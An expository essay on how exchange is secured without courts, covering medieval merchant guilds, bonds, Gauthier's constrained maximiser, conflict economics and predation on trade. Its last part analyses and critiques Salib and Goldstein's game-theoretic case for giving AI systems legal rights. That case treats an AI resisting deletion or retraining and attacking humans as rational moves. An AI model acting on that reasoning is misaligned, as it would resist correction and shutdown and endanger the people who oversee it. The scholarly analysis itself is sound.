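Suppose that 100 merchants visit a city each season and that their trade is worth 1,000,000 silver pennies. If one stays away, the others take over nearly all his business and the total falls by only 100. If *n* stay away, it falls by 100*n*². The city collects a 10% tax and spends half of it on protecting the merchants. By withholding protection from one of them, it saves 500 this season. If he never returns, it loses 5 in each later season, which is worth 45 today when the discount factor δ is 0.9. If two friends leave with him, the loss is still only 405. Even for a more patient city, with a δ of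 0.99, losing one merchant costs 495, which is less than the 500 it saves. In the published model each merchant is vanishingly small, and no δ below 1 is high enough for the loss of one merchant's trade to deter the city.

The ruler can therefore rob merchants one at a time. If all 100 left whenever he abused any of them, he would lose 50,000 a season, which has a present value of 450,000 when δ is 0.9. Protecting nobody would save him only 50,000. A collective boycott makes his promise credible because it puts all his revenue at risk, rather than the small part that comes from the merchant he abused.

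The merchants' threat to boycott has to be credible too. As more of them stay away, those who keep trading become more valuable to the city, and it has more reason to treat them well. In this example, when δ is 0.9, the city could credibly protect as many as 94 merchants who ignored the boycott. If that many came, the boycott would cost the city only 1,620, less than the 2,000 it could save by withholding protection from four merchants. A guild therefore needs some way to punish members who trade during a boycott. Many guilds could take away a member's profitable privileges in his home town.

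The history of Bruges fits this view well. German merchants obtained privileges there in 1252, but the city kept violating them. In 1280 the Germans and most other foreign merchants moved their trade to Aardenburg. When they returned two years later, Bruges respected the rights of the other foreigners but continued to ignore those of the Germans. Greif argues that this happened because the German office in Bruges had authority only over the merchants who were there, so it could not stop others from taking their place.

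In 1284 several German towns imposed an embargo on Norway. Bremen refused to join, and the others shut its merchants out of every German trading office abroad. The Germans could now discipline a whole town. When they boycotted Bruges on their own from 1307 to 1309, the city gave in and kept the agreements that followed. During another boycott in 1358, Bruges offered special privileges to Cologne. Cologne refused them because the German towns, by then organised as the Hansa, had threatened to permanently exclude anyone who broke the boycott. Bruges came to terms in 1360.

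Some of Greif's other evidence is weaker. After Genoa signed a security agreement with a North African ruler in 1161, its trade there rose from under 500 lire a year to 1,057. But the agreement also cut customs duties slightly, and Greif says it held because Genoa and the ruler were political allies. The rise in trade suggests that merchants cared about security, but not that a guild provided it.

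Many economic historians think guilds existed mainly to win privileges and keep prices high. Greif asks why, in that case, powerful rulers helped foreign merchants to organise. He answers that a ruler gains when merchants can punish him, because they will not come if he can rob them with impunity. That is plausible, although a ruler might also tolerate a cartel in return for a share of its profits. The Hansa used the same power to secure its members' safety and, later, to crush rival traders.

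### Hostages

In this literature, a hostage is anything valuable that a party will lose by breaking a promise. In *Credible Commitments*, the economist Oliver Williamson (1983) contrasts commitments backed by hostages, which both sides make to protect a relationship, with threats, which one side makes to get ahead of a rival. He finds both mainly where people make specialised investments they cannot undo. For example, a supplier who builds a factory to make parts for a single car company is safer if the car company has paid for some of the machinery and would lose it by leaving.

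Suppose that the buyer and seller play the goods game once, and that each first deposits a bond of 2 with someone they both trust. A party who cheats loses the bond. The payoffs, with the buyer's first, become:

| | Seller delivers | Seller does not deliver |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays** | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Buyer does not pay** | 3, 0 | −1, −1 |

If the seller delivers, the buyer gets 3 whether he pays or not. If she doesn't deliver, he gets 0 by paying and −1 by not paying. Paying is never worse for him, and with a bond slightly above 2, paying is strictly better whatever she does. The same holds for the seller. Bonds therefore work in a single exchange and in the known last round of a longer relationship.

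The holder of the bonds has to be honest, though. If there is no trustworthy third party and the seller holds the buyer's money herself, she can deliver the goods and then keep the bond, so he has only exchanged one risk for another. It helps if the bond is an object that is precious to its owner and useless to anyone else, like a family portrait. She would have no use for it herself, and if each side holds such an object, they can return both at the same moment. Even then, she could demand a ransom for it. The buyer also has to believe that she would destroy the portrait if he cheated, even though she would gain nothing by then from doing so.

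Paying the bond to the victim reduces the loss from being cheated, but it also gives each side a reason to accuse the other falsely. Few people can afford a bond large enough to deter seizure as well as breach, or would trust anyone to hold it.

A party can also show what kind of partner it is by giving something up before trading, since a person who plans to cheat once and leave has less reason to spend money on being accepted. Leeson (2008), in *Social Distance and Self-Enforcing Exchange*, argues that group punishment stops working in large and diverse populations, but strangers can still trade if they first send signals that reduce the social distance between them. He supports this with evidence of trade between groups in precolonial Africa.

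### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The buyer would need neither a court nor a bond if he were the sort of person who pays and the seller could tell. Gauthier built a theory of morality on this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), partly to answer Hobbes's Foole. He compares straightforward maximisers, who always do whatever serves them best at the time, with constrained maximisers, who keep fair agreements with people they expect to keep them too, even when they could gain by cheating. Constrained maximisers treat everyone else as a straightforward maximiser would, so they do not knowingly let anyone exploit them.

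Whether it pays to be like this depends on how well people can read each other. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise both cheat. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, he mistakes him for one of his own kind with probability *q*, and gets cheated. In a single goods game, a constrained maximiser can expect

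1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*,

because cooperation gets him 2 more than mutual cheating and being exploited gets him 1 less. A straightforward maximiser can expect

1 + 4*rq*,

because he gets 4 more than he would from mutual cheating whenever he fools someone. Constrained maximisers therefore do better if

*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*) / (2*r*).

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they do better on average than straightforward maximisers only if their chance of recognising each other (*p*) is more than 2.5 times their chance of being fooled (*q*). With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, constrained maximisers average 1.7 and straightforward maximisers 1.4. If *q* rises to 0.4, the averages are 1.6 and 1.8, so honesty is no longer the better strategy. If only one person in a hundred is a constrained maximiser, *p* must be more than 51.5 times *q*.

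Derek Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, objects that it would be even better to seem trustworthy without being so. He reports Gauthier's reply that people are too "translucent" to keep up the deception, since others can read them imperfectly but better than by guessing. On this view, the surest way to look trustworthy is to be trustworthy. The strength of the reply depends on *p* and *q*, which vary by setting. A neighbour of twenty years may be easy to read, but a stranger who writes from another country is not, and a practised swindler works at raising *q*.

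Parfit's main objection applies even if nobody can deceive anyone. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argues that it is rational to acquire the disposition, because people who have it do better, and that it is therefore rational to act on it. Parfit denies that the second claim follows from the first. He imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other perfectly. One becomes disposed to carry out his threats and tries to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The other can stay free only by becoming disposed to ignore threats. That may be a good disposition to acquire, but if the first man makes his threat anyway, Parfit thinks it would be irrational to ignore it, because doing so will kill them both.

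A seller may not care which of them is right, only whether the buyer will pay. If he has become someone who pays, she can trust his promise even if a philosopher would call it irrational to keep. But the promise is not a credible commitment in the usual sense, because on Friday he would still be better off keeping the money, and she is relying on him being unable or unwilling to reconsider.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines the calculation by including cases where only one of two constrained maximisers recognises the other, so one accidentally exploits the other. He still finds the argument defective as an account of strategic choice. It can be read as applying only to one person joining a population that follows fixed rules. If everyone chooses a disposition at once, *r* depends on all their choices. In the goods game, with *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, constrained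 maximisers do better only once they make up more than a fifth of the population. Below that, each person does better by remaining a straightforward maximiser, even though all would gain if enough of them changed together.

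## The view that what each side could seize governs what they trade

Judges, bonds and a trustworthy character help two parties who already want to trade. Some economists first ask why either party would pay for something it could take. In *Vulnerable Trade*, Anderton and Carter (2004) quote a 1994 address in which the economist Jack Hirshleifer complained that his colleagues had overlooked the "dark side of the force". He said that people can get rich by making things to exchange, but that "you can grab goods that someone else has produced".

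On this view, people divide their effort among producing, trading and taking, according to which benefits them most. Herschel Grossman's *Producers and Predators* (1998) explores models in which people choose whether to produce or to prey on producers, and producers choose how much effort to put into guarding what they make. Guarding takes labor away from production even if no robber ever comes.

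The cost of arming can be large. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) put world military spending in 2023 at over $2 trillion, or about 2.3% of world output. They report that current estimates of the loss from trade restrictions are much smaller, from 0.01% to 0.2%.

### How arms turn into shares

To analyse such choices, economists need a rule for who wins when both sides are armed. They call it a contest success function, and it gives each side's chance of winning from what the two have spent on arms. In the version that Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe as the most common, a side that spends *G*₁ against a rival's *G*₂ wins with probability

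*G*₁ᵐ / (*G*₁ᵐ + *G*₂ᵐ),

where *m* measures how much arms matter. If *m* is 1, a side that spends 30 against 10 wins three times in four. If *m* is 0.5, it wins about 63% of the time. Grossman and Kim used a version that can favour the defender, so that an attacker who spends the same amount has less than an even chance. Two sides that would rather not fight can treat these probabilities as shares and divide the disputed goods accordingly.

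Suppose that two parties have 100 units of resources each, and that a unit can go into arms or into producing one unit of goods. Everything they produce is up for division, in proportion to their arms. The first party then gets

[*G*₁ / (*G*₁ + *G*₂)] × (200 − *G*₁ − *G*₂) = 200*G*₁ / (*G*₁ + *G*₂) − *G*₁.

If the party spends slightly more on arms, it gives up that amount and gains 200*G*₂ / (*G*₁ + *G*₂)² per extra unit. It should keep arming until that gain falls to 1. Since the parties are identical, both choose the same amount *G*, so 200 / 4*G* = 1 and *G* is 50. Each spends half of its resources on arms. Together they produce 100, and each gets 50. If property were secure, each would have 100.

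When each party spends 50 on arms, neither can do better by changing only its own spending. Cutting it to 40 would leave that party with 48.9, and raising it to 60 would leave it with 49.1. Both would gain by disarming together, but if one spent nothing, the other could spend 1 and take the remaining 199. As in the goods game, each does what is best for itself and both end up worse off, but here the whole loss comes from arming for a fight that never happens.

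Real societies spend much less than half of their output on arms, partly because most of what they produce cannot be seized. When two parties dispute a prize of fixed size and *m* is 1, each spends a quarter of the prize's value on arms. If only 20 of the 200 units were in dispute, each party would therefore spend 5 and end up with 95.

The usual rule may also make disarmament look harder than it is, because it lets a single gun win everything from an unarmed neighbour. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe another rule in which the odds depend on the difference between the two sides' arms. If arms are weak enough under that rule, spending 10 units on them against an unarmed neighbour might raise a party's share only from 50% to 51%. The party would then get about 97 of the remaining 190 units, instead of the 100 it would get by staying unarmed, so both could safely stay unarmed. In 2006, Garfinkel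 and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate any of these rules from data.

Insecure property also changes who gets what. Suppose two parties each have 100 units of resources, and one can turn a unit into four units of goods while the other can turn it into only one. With secure property, they would have 400 and 100 units of goods. If arms determine how all the goods are divided, the productive party gives up four times as much output for each unit it puts into arms, so it arms less. It uses about 42 units for arms and the other uses about 83, and they end up with 83 and 167 units of goods respectively. The less productive party does better than it would under secure property, so it has no reason to help make property secure unless someone compensates it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas think this helps explain why, for much of history, the people with the highest material rewards were warriors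 or had power over them.

### Why armed rivals usually settle

The two identical parties have each spent 50 on arms and have 100 units of goods to divide between them. If a war would destroy 20% of the goods, the winner would get 80. Each side has an even chance of winning, so each expects 40 from fighting. Both therefore prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40, such as 50–50, 45–55 or 58–42, to war.

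This bargaining range is as wide as the amount that war would destroy. If one side gains more arms, the range shifts in its favour but does not disappear. If one side had a 70% chance of winning, it would expect 56 from war and its rival would expect 24, so the stronger side could get anything from 56 to 76 in a peaceful deal. The parties do not need a court to uphold the deal, because each can fight if the other tries to take more.

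Dislike of risk widens the range of settlements both sides would accept. Someone whose satisfaction rises with the square root of his wealth would accept a guaranteed 20 in place of an even chance of 80 or nothing. War can also leave resources with people who can't make full use of them, for example when the winner gets all the land but has too few people to farm it.

How the parties expect to divide the goods affects how much they arm beforehand. If they divide the goods in proportion to their chances of winning, each still spends 50 on arms and ends up with 50. If instead each gets what it would expect from war plus half of whatever peace saves, arms affect only part of the outcome, so each spends about 44 and ends up with about 56. Garfinkel and Skaperdas conclude that norms that give threats less weight can leave everyone better off, even where no authority enforces them.

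Rivals sometimes fight even though war is much more wasteful than peace. A common explanation is that each side knows its own strength better than its rival does and has a reason to exaggerate it, so they may fail to agree on a division. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that war may be worthwhile if it removes a rival for good, because the winner no longer has to arm.

### When the prospect of trade makes peace more expensive

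So far the parties have divided goods without trading. Now suppose they can produce 100 each, but only by working together. Each could instead work alone and make something less valuable that nobody can take. If working alone yields 60, both will work alone, because joint work leaves each with only 50 once they have armed themselves. Each then loses 40 compared with secure cooperation, although neither has cheated or stolen. If working alone yields 40, joint work is better for both, but it still may not happen, since neither can start it without the other.

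The prospect of trade can also increase arming. In *Insecure Property and the Efficiency of Exchange* (2002), Skaperdas and Syropoulos consider two parties who claim the same land. Each also has labour that nobody can take, which it can use to farm or to make guns. They compare a limited settlement, in which the parties bargain over the land and then have no further dealings, with what they call exchange, in which the parties also expect to trade land, labour or crops. In both cases, the least each side will accept is what it would get from war.

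Suppose that each party has 100 units of labour, that they dispute 200 units of land, and that a farm's output is the square root of its land times its labour. If they shared the land equally without arming, each would produce 100. Working through the model with these numbers gives the following results:

| | Labour each spends on guns | Output each ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal shares, no arms** | 0 | 100 |
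| **Limited settlement** | 35 | 80 |
| **Exchange** | 45 | 74 |

The parties are identical, so they have nothing to gain by trading with each other, but the expectation that they could trade leaves each of them about 6 worse off.

Extra land is worth more to a party that can trade. Without trade, a party that wins more land has to farm it with its own labour, and each additional field adds less to its output than the one before. If it can rent out the field or hire its neighbour's workers, the extra land keeps more of its value. Trade therefore gives both sides more reason to win land, so they buy more guns.

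Skaperdas and Syropoulos prove that identical or nearly identical parties always do better with a limited settlement than with exchange, provided both parties arm in both cases. Exchange is more likely to be better for both if they own very different things and so have more to gain from trade. It is also more likely to be better if less of the disputed resource is insecure, or if that resource accounts for more of the final output, since the parties would then be fighting over most of the output anyway.

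A limited settlement has its own commitment problem. Once the parties have paid for their guns, trading can only make them better off. If both expect to trade in the end, they will arm with that trade in mind from the start, so a ban on trade reduces arming only if they expect the ban to last.

Some historical restrictions on trade may have worked this way. Skaperdas and Syropoulos point to feudal Europe, where land was hard to transfer and manors were almost self-sufficient, and to the mercantilist states that later shut rivals out of their markets for security reasons. They also note that Britain removed internal barriers to trade while its property rights were becoming more secure. These examples fit the model but are weak evidence for it, because a state that was growing stronger might have both protected property and abolished local tolls without either change causing the other.

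Trade with outsiders can have a similar effect. Skaperdas and Vaidya describe a country where two groups compete for oil-producing land and labour can make either butter or guns. Suppose the country has 100 units of land and 100 of labour, half of the land is open to capture, and people spend half their income on oil and half on butter. Without foreign trade, a unit of oil costs 0.8 units of butter, and the two groups together use 20 units of labour to make guns.

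If the country opens to trade and the world price of oil is 1.33, the land becomes more valuable and spending on guns rises to 33. Although the country now sells its oil for more, its people end up about 3% worse off than without trade. Trade benefits them only if the world price is above about 2.2, nearly three times the original price at home. If oil is cheaper abroad than at home, trade helps because the country gets cheap oil and the groups have less to fight over.

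Evidence from Colombia supports the link between prices and violence. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite a study by Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas, which found that the 137% rise in oil prices between 1998 and 2005 led to an additional 14% increase in paramilitary attacks in the average oil-producing municipality. This doesn't show that Colombia would have been better off without oil exports, since that also depends on what the exports earned.

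Trade can also strengthen a potential enemy. A rival that grows richer can buy more weapons, and matching them may cost more than the trade was worth. The political scientist Joanne Gowa called this the security externality of trade. Skaperdas and Vaidya describe a model of two unequal countries in which the smaller one gains relatively more from trade and arms more heavily than it otherwise would. If the larger country is big enough, it cuts off trade.

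### Goods at risk on the way to market

Sometimes people's property is safe at home and becomes vulnerable only when they try to sell it. In *Commercial Policy in a Predatory World*, Anderson repeats a report in *The Economist* about a beer truck in Cameroon that met 47 roadblocks in 313 miles and lost a third of its load to extortion. He also cites estimates he made earlier with Douglas Marcouiller, which suggest that insecurity reduces Latin American trade as much as protectionist policies do.

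Anderton and Carter model this kind of risk. One trader starts with 800 units of one good and 100 of another, and his partner has the reverse. Each trader's welfare is the square root of his two quantities multiplied together, which is 283 if they do not trade. If trade is secure, each sends the other 350 units of his plentiful good, so both have 450 of each good and their welfare rises to 450.

Now suppose each trader can raid the other's shipments, and effort spent on attack is half as effective as effort spent on defence. Each trader spends 75 units guarding his own exports and 55 attacking his partner's. Raiders take 27% of what the traders send, so a trader has to send about 1.37 units for every one that gets through. Both therefore send less, and the amount they successfully exchange falls from 350 units to 205. Their welfare is 380, lower than with secure trade but still much higher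 than with no trade.

Trade always helps in this model because a trader who keeps his goods at home keeps all of them. In the land dispute, refusing to trade offered no such protection, since the parties had to arm either way.

Trade can still disappear if attack becomes effective enough. In one version of their model, Anderton and Carter make only one of the two goods easier to steal. The exporter of that good keeps trading until attacks on it are 28.5 times as effective as defence, when he would do just as well without trade. In another version, both goods become easier to steal and the traders send less and less. Spending on attack and defence rises at first but later falls because there is little left to take. Little theft therefore does not prove that trade is safe, since people may have stopped sending their goods.

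Anderson (2018), in *N-S Trade with Weak Institutions*, looks at theft and extortion in the ports and warehouses of a poor country. His main example is India in the seventeenth century, where the East India Company's silver sat in warehouses for months because its ships could come and go only with the seasonal winds. In his model, people in the poor country either work or prey on trade, and they move between the two until both pay the same. Without patrols, a shipment gets through with probability

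1 / (1 + θ × predators / workers),

where workers are those of both countries, and θ measures how easily predators find their targets. If θ is 2 and there is one predator for every ten workers, 83% of shipments get through. If patrols defeat half of the successful attacks, 92% do.

In Anderson's model, the number of predators stays the same as trade becomes cheaper and workers become more productive, unless productivity rises so much that trade becomes completely secure. Both changes make honest work pay better, but they also make the goods that predators steal more valuable, and the two effects cancel out. The exact balance depends on his assumptions about what people buy, and he says that under other assumptions predation could rise or fall.

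The two countries may also have opposite interests in policing trade, even if secure trade would benefit both. When the rich country pays for patrols, some predators take up honest work, and the poor country produces more of its export. The price of that export falls, often by enough to leave the poor country worse off than before, while the rich country gains. Trade may even be worse for a country's people than no trade at all, but a weak government may be unable to organise a withdrawal.

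### When people trade, raid or do both

The same parties can both trade with and raid each other. Anderton, Anderton and Carter (1999), in *Economic Activity in the Shadow of Conflict*, combine theft with trade based on comparative advantage, in which each side specialises in the good it can produce by giving up less of other goods than the other side would. They find that the gains from trade can subdue conflict, but that the parties still use resources to keep the peace, which changes what they exchange. If seizure is tempting enough, neither side specialises and they do not trade at all. A party that makes only cloth depends on a neighbour for food, which is dangerous if the neighbour would rather take the cloth than trade for it.

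In *Mutual Raiding of Production and the Emergence of Exchange*, Hausken (2004) argues that if stolen goods are of little enough use to the thief, the two sides trade and don't raid. If attack is much more effective than defence, they raid and don't trade. They do both when stolen goods are worth less to the thief than to their owner and defence is not too much weaker than attack. On this account, a farmer's grain is at greater risk than a weaver's half-finished cloth, because a raider can eat the grain but may not know how to finish the cloth.

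Good defences can also eliminate raiding. In Hoffmann (2007), *Enforcement of Property Rights in a Barter Economy*, each side builds its defences before the other decides whether to attack, and goods are safe once they have changed hands. If attack is weak enough compared with defence, neither side attacks and they trade as much as they would if property were fully secure, losing only the resources they put into defence. When attack is more effective, they steal from each other and trade less. Trade makes theft less rewarding because a party that has already imported some of a good has less need to steal more of it.

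Other results are more pessimistic. In *Trade and Security, I* (Anderson and Marcouiller, 1997), people choose between production and predation, and trade survives only within a narrow range of conditions. Defence deters predators completely in about two-thirds of the cases where trade survives. *Anarchy and Autarky* (Anderson and Marcouiller, 2005) likewise finds no trade under most combinations of conditions if people cannot share risks or coordinate their defence. Trade could still be likely in most real places, because real conditions may fall mainly within the narrow range where trade survives. Many merchants also did coordinate their defence, as the guilds' boycotts of Bruges illustrate.

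### How far trade can restrain seizure

Economists of conflict accept that both sides can gain from exchange and that those gains can discourage fighting. They also expect armed rivals to settle most of their disputes peacefully. But they don't think the gains from trade are enough to make either side safe, because the gains have to exceed the cost of the arms that trade requires, and the prospect of trade can itself raise that cost. They think prices depend on what each side could get by fighting as well as on how much each values the goods, so a party that could get 56 by fighting will not accept 50 in a bargain, even if neither side mentions war.

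Most of these models cover a single encounter, so they leave out the threat to end future cooperation that keeps Hume's farmers honest. Garfinkel and Skaperdas acknowledge that repeated dealings can support lower spending on arms. Suppose that the two parties with 100 units each meet every round and agree not to arm, and that any breach sends both back to spending 50. Keeping the agreement is worth 100 a round. A party that secretly buys a few guns can take almost 200 once, but gets only 50 in each later round. It therefore keeps the agreement if

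100 / (1 − δ) ≥ 200 + 50δ / (1 − δ),

which requires a δ of at least two-thirds.

Even without a court, patient parties could therefore avoid arming altogether, provided that each would notice the other's guns in time to respond in the next round. This also requires that a party that loses everything in one round has another 100 units to arm with in the next. If the attack destroys that party instead, the attacker has no retaliation to fear.

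## The view that many small enforceable contracts can make peace worth more than attack

Salib and Goldstein consider attacks between humans and future AI systems that have their own goals and can plan about as well as people. They focus on attacks that leave nobody able to retaliate. No court could enforce a promise not to attack, because a successful attacker could destroy the court too. But they argue that a court can keep the peace indirectly by enforcing ordinary contracts for goods and services. If each side expects enough of these deals, it would lose more by attacking than it could gain.

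### The game without contracts

Under current law, an AI system is property, usually of the company that built it, and the company can retrain or delete it at will. The company often has good reason to do so, since a system that shares 40% of its goals is worth less to it than a replacement that shares 80%. A system that foresees this has reason to resist, because it cannot pursue its own goals once deleted. The company gets the benefit of the shutdown, but everyone who might side with the company shares the risk of retaliation.

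Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to "moderate-power" systems, which humans cannot reliably control but which cannot count on defeating humans either. They treat humans as one player and AI as the other. Each can attack the other or ignore it. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently, since a weaker blow would leave it able to strike back. For humans, this includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The payoffs, with the humans' first, are:

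| | AI ignores | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans ignore** | 3000, 3000 | 0, 5000 |
| **Humans attack** | 5000, 0 | 1000, 1000 |

A lone attacker gains the resources that the other side would have used. If both attack, they destroy most of what they could have won. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 rather than 3,000 if the other ignores it, and 1,000 rather than 0 if the other attacks. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the goods game, except that defecting means attacking the other side.

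The numbers are invented, and Salib and Goldstein say that only their order matters for this result. They acknowledge that other games could describe the same situation, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

### Why penalties and protective rights fail

Threatening to punish an AI for attacking would not help, because it already expects humans to shut it down and a court could do little worse. Giving it rights could make it better off, so that it had something to lose. Many advocates of rights for AI want to protect it from the worst treatment, for example by forbidding its owner to delete it. The owner could still make it work almost all the time. Salib and Goldstein model such a law as follows, again with the humans' payoff first:

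| | AI obeys | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans exploit the AI** | 3500, 1500 | 1000, 1000 |
| **Humans ignore the AI** | 3000, 3000 | 0, 5000 |

Without the law, humans who attacked an AI that did not fight back would get 5,000 and the AI would get 0. The law moves 1,500 of the humans' 5,000 to the AI. When humans exploit it, the AI gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. Humans get 3,500 by exploiting an obedient AI and 3,000 by ignoring it, so they exploit it. Both sides do better than they would at war.

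This works only if the transfer is the right size. The AI has to receive more than 1,000, or it will attack, and humans have to keep more than 3,000, or they will prefer to ignore the AI. With 5,000 to divide, any transfer between 1,000 and 2,000 works. But if a lone attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer works, even though the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma. If humans give up more than 1,000, they keep less than 2,999 and would do better to ignore the AI, which would then have reason to attack them.

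Even when a transfer does work, peace oddly depends on humans continuing to exploit the AI. If humans became kinder and left it alone, the AI could get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by obeying.

The promise is also hard to believe because everything the law gives the AI comes from humans, who would therefore gain by repealing it. An AI that expects repeal has reason to attack first. The problem is worse if humans expect the AI to grow stronger, because they may prefer to fight while they can still win. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the Peloponnesian War, which Thucydides blamed on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power.

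### What contracts add

An AI needs computing power to pursue almost any goal, and humans own the computers. It might offer to design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. Today the other party could take the vaccine and refuse to pay, or the AI's owner could confiscate whatever it earned. If courts enforced the contract, the payoffs of the goods game would become:

| | Seller delivers | Seller does not deliver |
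|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Buyer does not pay** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

If one party cheats an honest partner, both now end up with 2 after damages and legal costs, so each does better by honoring the contract, whatever the other does.

A payoff of 3 is tiny next to the 5,000 from a lone attack, but the parties can trade again and again, whereas an attack ends the game. Salib and Goldstein therefore combine the two games. In every round, each side can trade or attack. If both trade, they collect their 3 and play another round. After 1,667 rounds each has 5,001, which is more than it could have got by attacking. The choice then looks like this:

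| | AI trades | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans trade** | more than 5000 each | 0, 5000 |
| **Humans attack** | 5000, 0 | 1000, 1000 |

Unlike a ban on deletion, trade adds to what both sides have. In the original game they could have at most 6,000 between them. After 1,667 rounds of trade they have just over 10,000, and the total is still growing. Humans therefore have a self-interested reason to respect the AI's rights. This assumes that humans will still have something worth selling, which Salib and Goldstein think they may, because of comparative advantage.

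In this model the court deters breach, and the prospect of further trade deters seizure. But two parties patient enough to forgo a gain of 5,000 from seizure hardly need a court to stop them breaching a contract for a gain of 2. Without a court, honest trade in the goods game requires a discount factor δ of only 0.5, and restraint from attack requires a much higher one. In reality, "humans" and "AI" would be millions of separate traders, and courts would matter most for the many who dealt with each other only once. Salib and Goldstein make a similar point in reply to the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, who showed that neighbours often settle disputes through informal norms. They think such norms work in small communities but not in a large economy where most deals are between strangers.

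### The rights they propose

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems three basic rights:

- **Contract.** An AI could make agreements and sue a party that broke them.
- **Property.** An AI could own things, including money. Otherwise anyone could confiscate what it earned.
- **Tort.** An AI could sue people who wrongfully damaged it or its property. If people could destroy it at will, their offers would amount to threats.

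Corporations already have the right to make contracts, own property and sue, although they are not human and pursue goals that their customers do not share. The argument depends only on whether an AI responds to incentives, not on whether it is conscious or can suffer.

One of their historical examples of how insecure property can discourage trade is the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants and took the assets of those it convicted. Foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants because they could not recover loans from borrowers the Inquisition had imprisoned.

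They would deny AI systems some rights that people have. One is the right to self-improvement, because an AI that suddenly became much stronger could upset the balance that makes trade worthwhile. Another is the right to reproduce, since an AI can copy itself far faster than people can have children. A broad right to privacy could let an AI hide its strength, which would make war more likely. They take no firm position on whether AI systems should vote, but note that foreign companies can usually enforce contracts in countries where they have no political rights.

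### How patient the parties must be

The figure of 1,667 rounds depends on valuing a payoff in the distant future as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting future payoffs would generally just mean that trade needed more rounds to be worth more than attack. Their article does not include the arithmetic, which shows that this is true only for very patient parties.

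If each round is discounted by a factor δ, endless trade at 3 a round is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. If δ is 0.9995, endless trade is worth 6,000, but its value takes about 3,583 rounds to pass 5,000, compared with 1,667 without discounting. If δ is 0.999, endless trade is worth only 3,000.

The required δ of 0.9994 is harder to meet when rounds are longer. If a round lasts a day, a party meets it by valuing a payoff a year away at about 80% or more of the same payoff today, which most people and firms do. If a round lasts a year, trade prevents attack only at interest rates below about 0.06%. At a 5% interest rate, a payoff of 3 every year is worth only 63 today. If δ instead reflects the risk that the relationship will end, that risk can be no more than about 1 in 1,667 each year.

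The gap is so large because a payoff of 3 every day comes to 1,095 a year, more than a fifth of what an attacker could seize. That is realistic only if both sides gain a lot from trade. At an interest rate of 5%, each side must gain about 240 a year, or 3 from each of about 80 trades, for seizing 5,000 not to be worthwhile. Whether peace is worth more than attack depends on how much each side gains from trade in a year compared with what it could seize. It makes no difference whether those gains come from many small contracts or a few large ones, provided that courts can enforce them.

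Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to become "astronomical" in the long run. Growth makes trade more valuable, but it may not be enough to make peace worth more than attack. At an interest rate of 5%, the yearly payoff of 3 is worth 63 in total if it stays constant and 105 if it grows by 2% a year. The total is unlimited only if the gains grow at least as fast as the interest rate.

### Whether an attacker keeps its earlier gains

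The model also has an unusual rule that replaces an attacker's total payoff for the whole game with the figure in the table, however much the attacker has already earned. A party that has earned 5,001 from trade and then attacks successfully ends up with 5,000, so it loses 1.

A real attacker would normally keep what it had already earned, so it would compare 5,000 only with the value of future trade. If the game has no fixed end, this makes little difference, because the parties face the same comparison in every round and trade still deters attack if δ is at least 0.9994. But the 1,667 rounds must now be in the future, since past rounds do not make either party safer.

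If the game has a fixed end, the result depends on whether an attacker keeps its earlier gains. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge in another footnote that their peaceful outcome requires a game with no set number of rounds, yet the worked example in their appendix has three. Each side earns 4 a round from honest trade, a lone attacker gets 10, and each gets 2 if both attack. A party that trades in all three rounds earns 12, while one that attacks in the third ends with 10, without its earlier gains, so it prefers to trade.

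If the attacker keeps the 8 it earned in the first two rounds, it ends with 18 rather than 12. Both sides would therefore attack in the third round and, by backward induction, in the first, so each would get only 2. The appendix avoids this result only because an attack wipes out the attacker's earlier gains.

### Why both sides must expect peace

Even when trade is worth more than a successful attack, peace and mutual attack are both equilibria. If humans expect the AI to attack, they get 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trading, so they attack. The same reasoning applies to the AI. The combined game is a stag hunt, in which each side should cooperate only if it expects the other to. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. Each can catch a hare alone, and a hunter who expects the others to go after hares should do the same.

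Salib and Goldstein recognise that their game has this structure. They argue that rational parties would still choose peace, because both sides prefer it to war and because it is risk-dominant, meaning that it is the better choice when the other side is equally likely to trade or attack. At those odds, attacking yields either 5,000 or 1,000, an average of 3,000. Trading yields an average of half the value of lasting trade, because it yields nothing if the other side attacks. Trade is therefore risk-dominant only if it is worth more than 6,000, but their model guarantees only that it is worth more than 5,000.

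If lasting trade is worth *V*, a party does better by trading as long as it thinks the chance of an attack is less than

(*V* − 5000) / (*V* − 4000).

| Value of lasting trade | Highest chance of attack at which trading is still the better choice |
|---|---|
| 5001 | 0.1% |
| 5100 | 9% |
| 5500 | 33% |
| 6000 | 50% |
| 10000 | 83% |

If trade is worth 5,001, attacking is the better choice for a party that thinks there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance of being attacked. Trade is then worth only 1 more than a successful attack, but a party that trades while the other attacks loses 1,000. If trade is worth 10,000, a party should trade even if it thinks the other side will probably attack. Trade therefore has to be worth much more than a successful attack to keep the peace between parties who do not trust each other.

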